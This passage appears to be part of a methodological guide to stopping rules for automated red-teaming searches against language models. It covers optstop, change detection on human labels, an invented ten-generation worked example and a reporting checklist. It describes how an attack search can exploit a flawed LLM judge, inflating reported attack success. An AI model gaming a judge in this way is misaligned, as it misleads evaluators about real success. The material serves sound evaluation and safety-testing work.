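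The Ladder repeats the old best score when the new one is worse, so it also hides the drops that a stopping rule is meant to detect. The tester should therefore see all the reserve judge's verdicts, while the search receives only an instruction to continue or stop. Even this instruction reveals a little information, and Dwork and colleagues show how to bound the resulting risk of a misleading result. Suppose a search undergoes ten yes-or-no checks on the same reserve data and may continue after one alarm but not two. Before the tenth check, there are ten possible histories: no alarm, or one alarm at any of the nine earlier checks. The chance of a misleading result at the tenth check is then at most ten times what it would be for a question fixed in advance. If the search received exact scores, there would be far more possible histories and the bound would be much weaker.

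### What optstop can and can't stop

Pilditch's tool, *optstop*, stops sampling once the credible interval for the success rate is narrow enough (its precision rule) or has almost stopped shrinking (its stabilization rule). It checks for stabilization by fitting a line to the interval's recent widths. *Optimal stopping*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), adds that the evaluation runs to its planned end if neither condition is met.

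The savings of 57% to 97% came from evaluations with about 2,000 planned trials each, and stopping early changed no score by more than 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a narrow interval can still be wrong. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time.

The safeguard for success rates below 1% matters most for red-teaming. A simplified version with one attack, no successes so far and a uniform prior shows its effect. The 97% interval then runs from 0 to

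$$1 - 0.03^{1/(n+1)}$$

after $n$ tries. It becomes narrower than 0.05 after 68 tries, but an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 50% chance of failing every one of them. With the safeguard's limit, which is five times stricter, the test continues for 348 tries and the chance of missing such an attack falls to about 3%. An attack that works once in 1,000 tries would still have a 71% chance of going unseen. None of the nine main validation settings activated the safeguard, because the lowest success rate was about 5%, so Pilditch tested it separately.

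The tool assumes that attempts are interchangeable, which isn't true of an adaptive search. Attempts 1 to 348 may come from weak early attacks and be poor evidence about attempt 400, so the rule could end the search just before its first success. If the success rate is rising, the average over all attempts is also too high for the early attacks and too low for the current ones.

Optstop is a tool for measuring frozen attacks, but testers could borrow its "shadow mode" for searches. This mode runs every planned trial and records where the tool would have stopped.

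### A complete stopping rule

The rule below is an invented example, not a published method. A tester would adapt its numbers to the target and the budget.

1. **Budget cap.** The search runs for at most ten generations of 200 attacks, and people provide at most 150 labels. Every behavior stays in the search until the end.
2. **Checking schedule.** After each generation, a person labels six new accepted attacks, picked at random after the removal of near-copies. The labeler doesn't see the score or the generation number, and the search doesn't see the labels.
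3. **Random audit.** The person also labels three random rejected attacks per generation. After the search, they label 40 more accepted attacks to estimate the judge's final precision.
4. **Change test.** The tester runs Page's test on the labels from accepted attacks, comparing precisions of 80% and 50%, with an alarm limit of 4.
5. **Response to an alarm.** The tester pauses the search, reads the refuted attacks and chooses from the table below.

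| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| A revised or different judge passes Wald's test on new labels, and the last sound generation contains confirmed attacks | Replace the judge, rescore the log and resume from that generation |
| A new judge passes, but most of the saved population descends from refuted attacks | Replace the judge and restart from new prompts |
| No available judge passes, or a second alarm follows a replacement | Stop, and mark behaviors without a confirmed attack as unresolved |

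Ten generations give 60 labels for the change test. If precision stays at 80%, the chance of a false alarm in that time is about 12%. A false alarm requires a pause and some extra labels but needn't end the search, so the tester can accept a higher false-alarm rate than if every alarm were final.

The two precision levels matter more than the alarm limit. With levels of 80% and 50%, any judge whose precision stays below about 66% tends to trigger an alarm. A tester who expects to read every accepted attack could tolerate much lower precision and might compare 40% with 15% instead.

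### The rule on a ten-generation search

In this invented search, ✓ means a person confirmed an accepted attack and ✗ means they refuted it. The last column is the number of accepted attacks multiplied by the share of the six labels that are ✓.

| Generation | Accepted out of 200 | Six labels | Page's total at end | Estimated real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | ✓✓✗✓✓✓ | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | ✓✓✓✓✓✓ | 0 | 16 |
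| 3 | 24 | ✓✗✓✓✗✓ | 0.45 | 16 |
| 4 | 30 | ✓✓✗✓✓✓ | 0 | 25 |
| 5 | 50 | ✗✓✗✓✓✗ | 1.34 | 25 |
| 6 | 80 | ✗✓✗✗✓✗ | **4.06** | 27 |
| *Judge replaced, search resumed from generation 4* | | | *Reset to 0* | |
| 7 | 28 | ✓✓✓✗✓✓ | 0 | 23 |
| 8 | 36 | ✗✓✓✓✗✓ | 0.45 | 24 |
| 9 | 40 | ✓✓✓✓✓✓ | 0 | 40 |
| 10 | 48 | ✓✓✓✓✗✓ | 0.45 | 40 |

The alarm comes with the last label of generation 6. Page's total was last at zero at the end of generation 4, so generation 4 is the last sound one. Through generation 4, people confirmed 20 of the 24 accepted attacks they checked, but in generations 5 and 6 they confirmed only 5 of 12. Accepted attacks rose from 30 to 80 between generations 4 and 6, so a test based only on the judge's verdicts would have shown rapid progress, but the estimated number of real successes barely changed.

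The last column matters because precision can fall while a search is still improving. If acceptances had risen from 30 to 120 and half had been real, the search would have been producing about 60 real successes per generation instead of 25. The alarm would still have been correct about the judge, but the tester might reasonably have continued the search and paid for more human review.

Suppose the tester reads the seven refuted attacks from generations 5 and 6 and finds that most of the responses are long but leave out the essential part. The tester rewrites the judge's rubric to require that part, then runs Wald's test on unlabeled saved attacks that the new judge accepts. People confirm nine of the first ten, which brings the total to −3.31, so the new judge passes. The tester rescores the log and resumes from generation 4.

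The search ends at its budget cap after generation 10, with no second alarm. Suppose 31 of the final 40 labeled attacks, all from generations 7 to 10, are confirmed. The estimated precision is 78%, with an ordinary 95% interval of about 62% to 88%. An ordinary interval is appropriate because the tester fixed the number of labels in advance and checked the results only once.

The audit of rejected attacks is much weaker. Even if none of the 30 labeled rejections is a real success, up to 9.5% of all rejections, or about 155 attacks, could be (the one-sided 95% limit). The figures for single generations are also rough, since six confirmations out of six are consistent with a precision as low as 54%.

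The rule uses 140 labels in total: 60 for the change test, 30 for rejected attacks, 10 for the new judge and 40 for the final estimate. At three minutes each, the labels take seven hours.

### What to report

Searches that stop at different times don't give directly comparable success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues liken a comparison between the best of 392 attempts and a single attempt to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. An adaptive stopping rule can create the same mismatch between two targets in one study, because each may receive a different number of attempts. A report on such a search should therefore disclose:

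- the behaviors tested, the definition of success, and whether the attack success rate counts behaviors or attempts
- the number of attempts on each behavior, the target's version and its randomness settings
- the version and instructions of every judge, and whether its verdicts influenced selection, stopping or only the final count
- the stopping rule as it stood before the search, including the budget, the checking schedule and the test's settings, along with any later changes
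- every alarm, the decision that followed, and the generation from which the search resumed
- the number of gold labels, how the tester chose the attacks to label, and which labels helped to repair a judge
- the final judge's precision and the estimated number of missed successes, both with intervals
- the behaviors that remain unresolved, listed separately from those where a search with a sound judge used its full budget and found nothing
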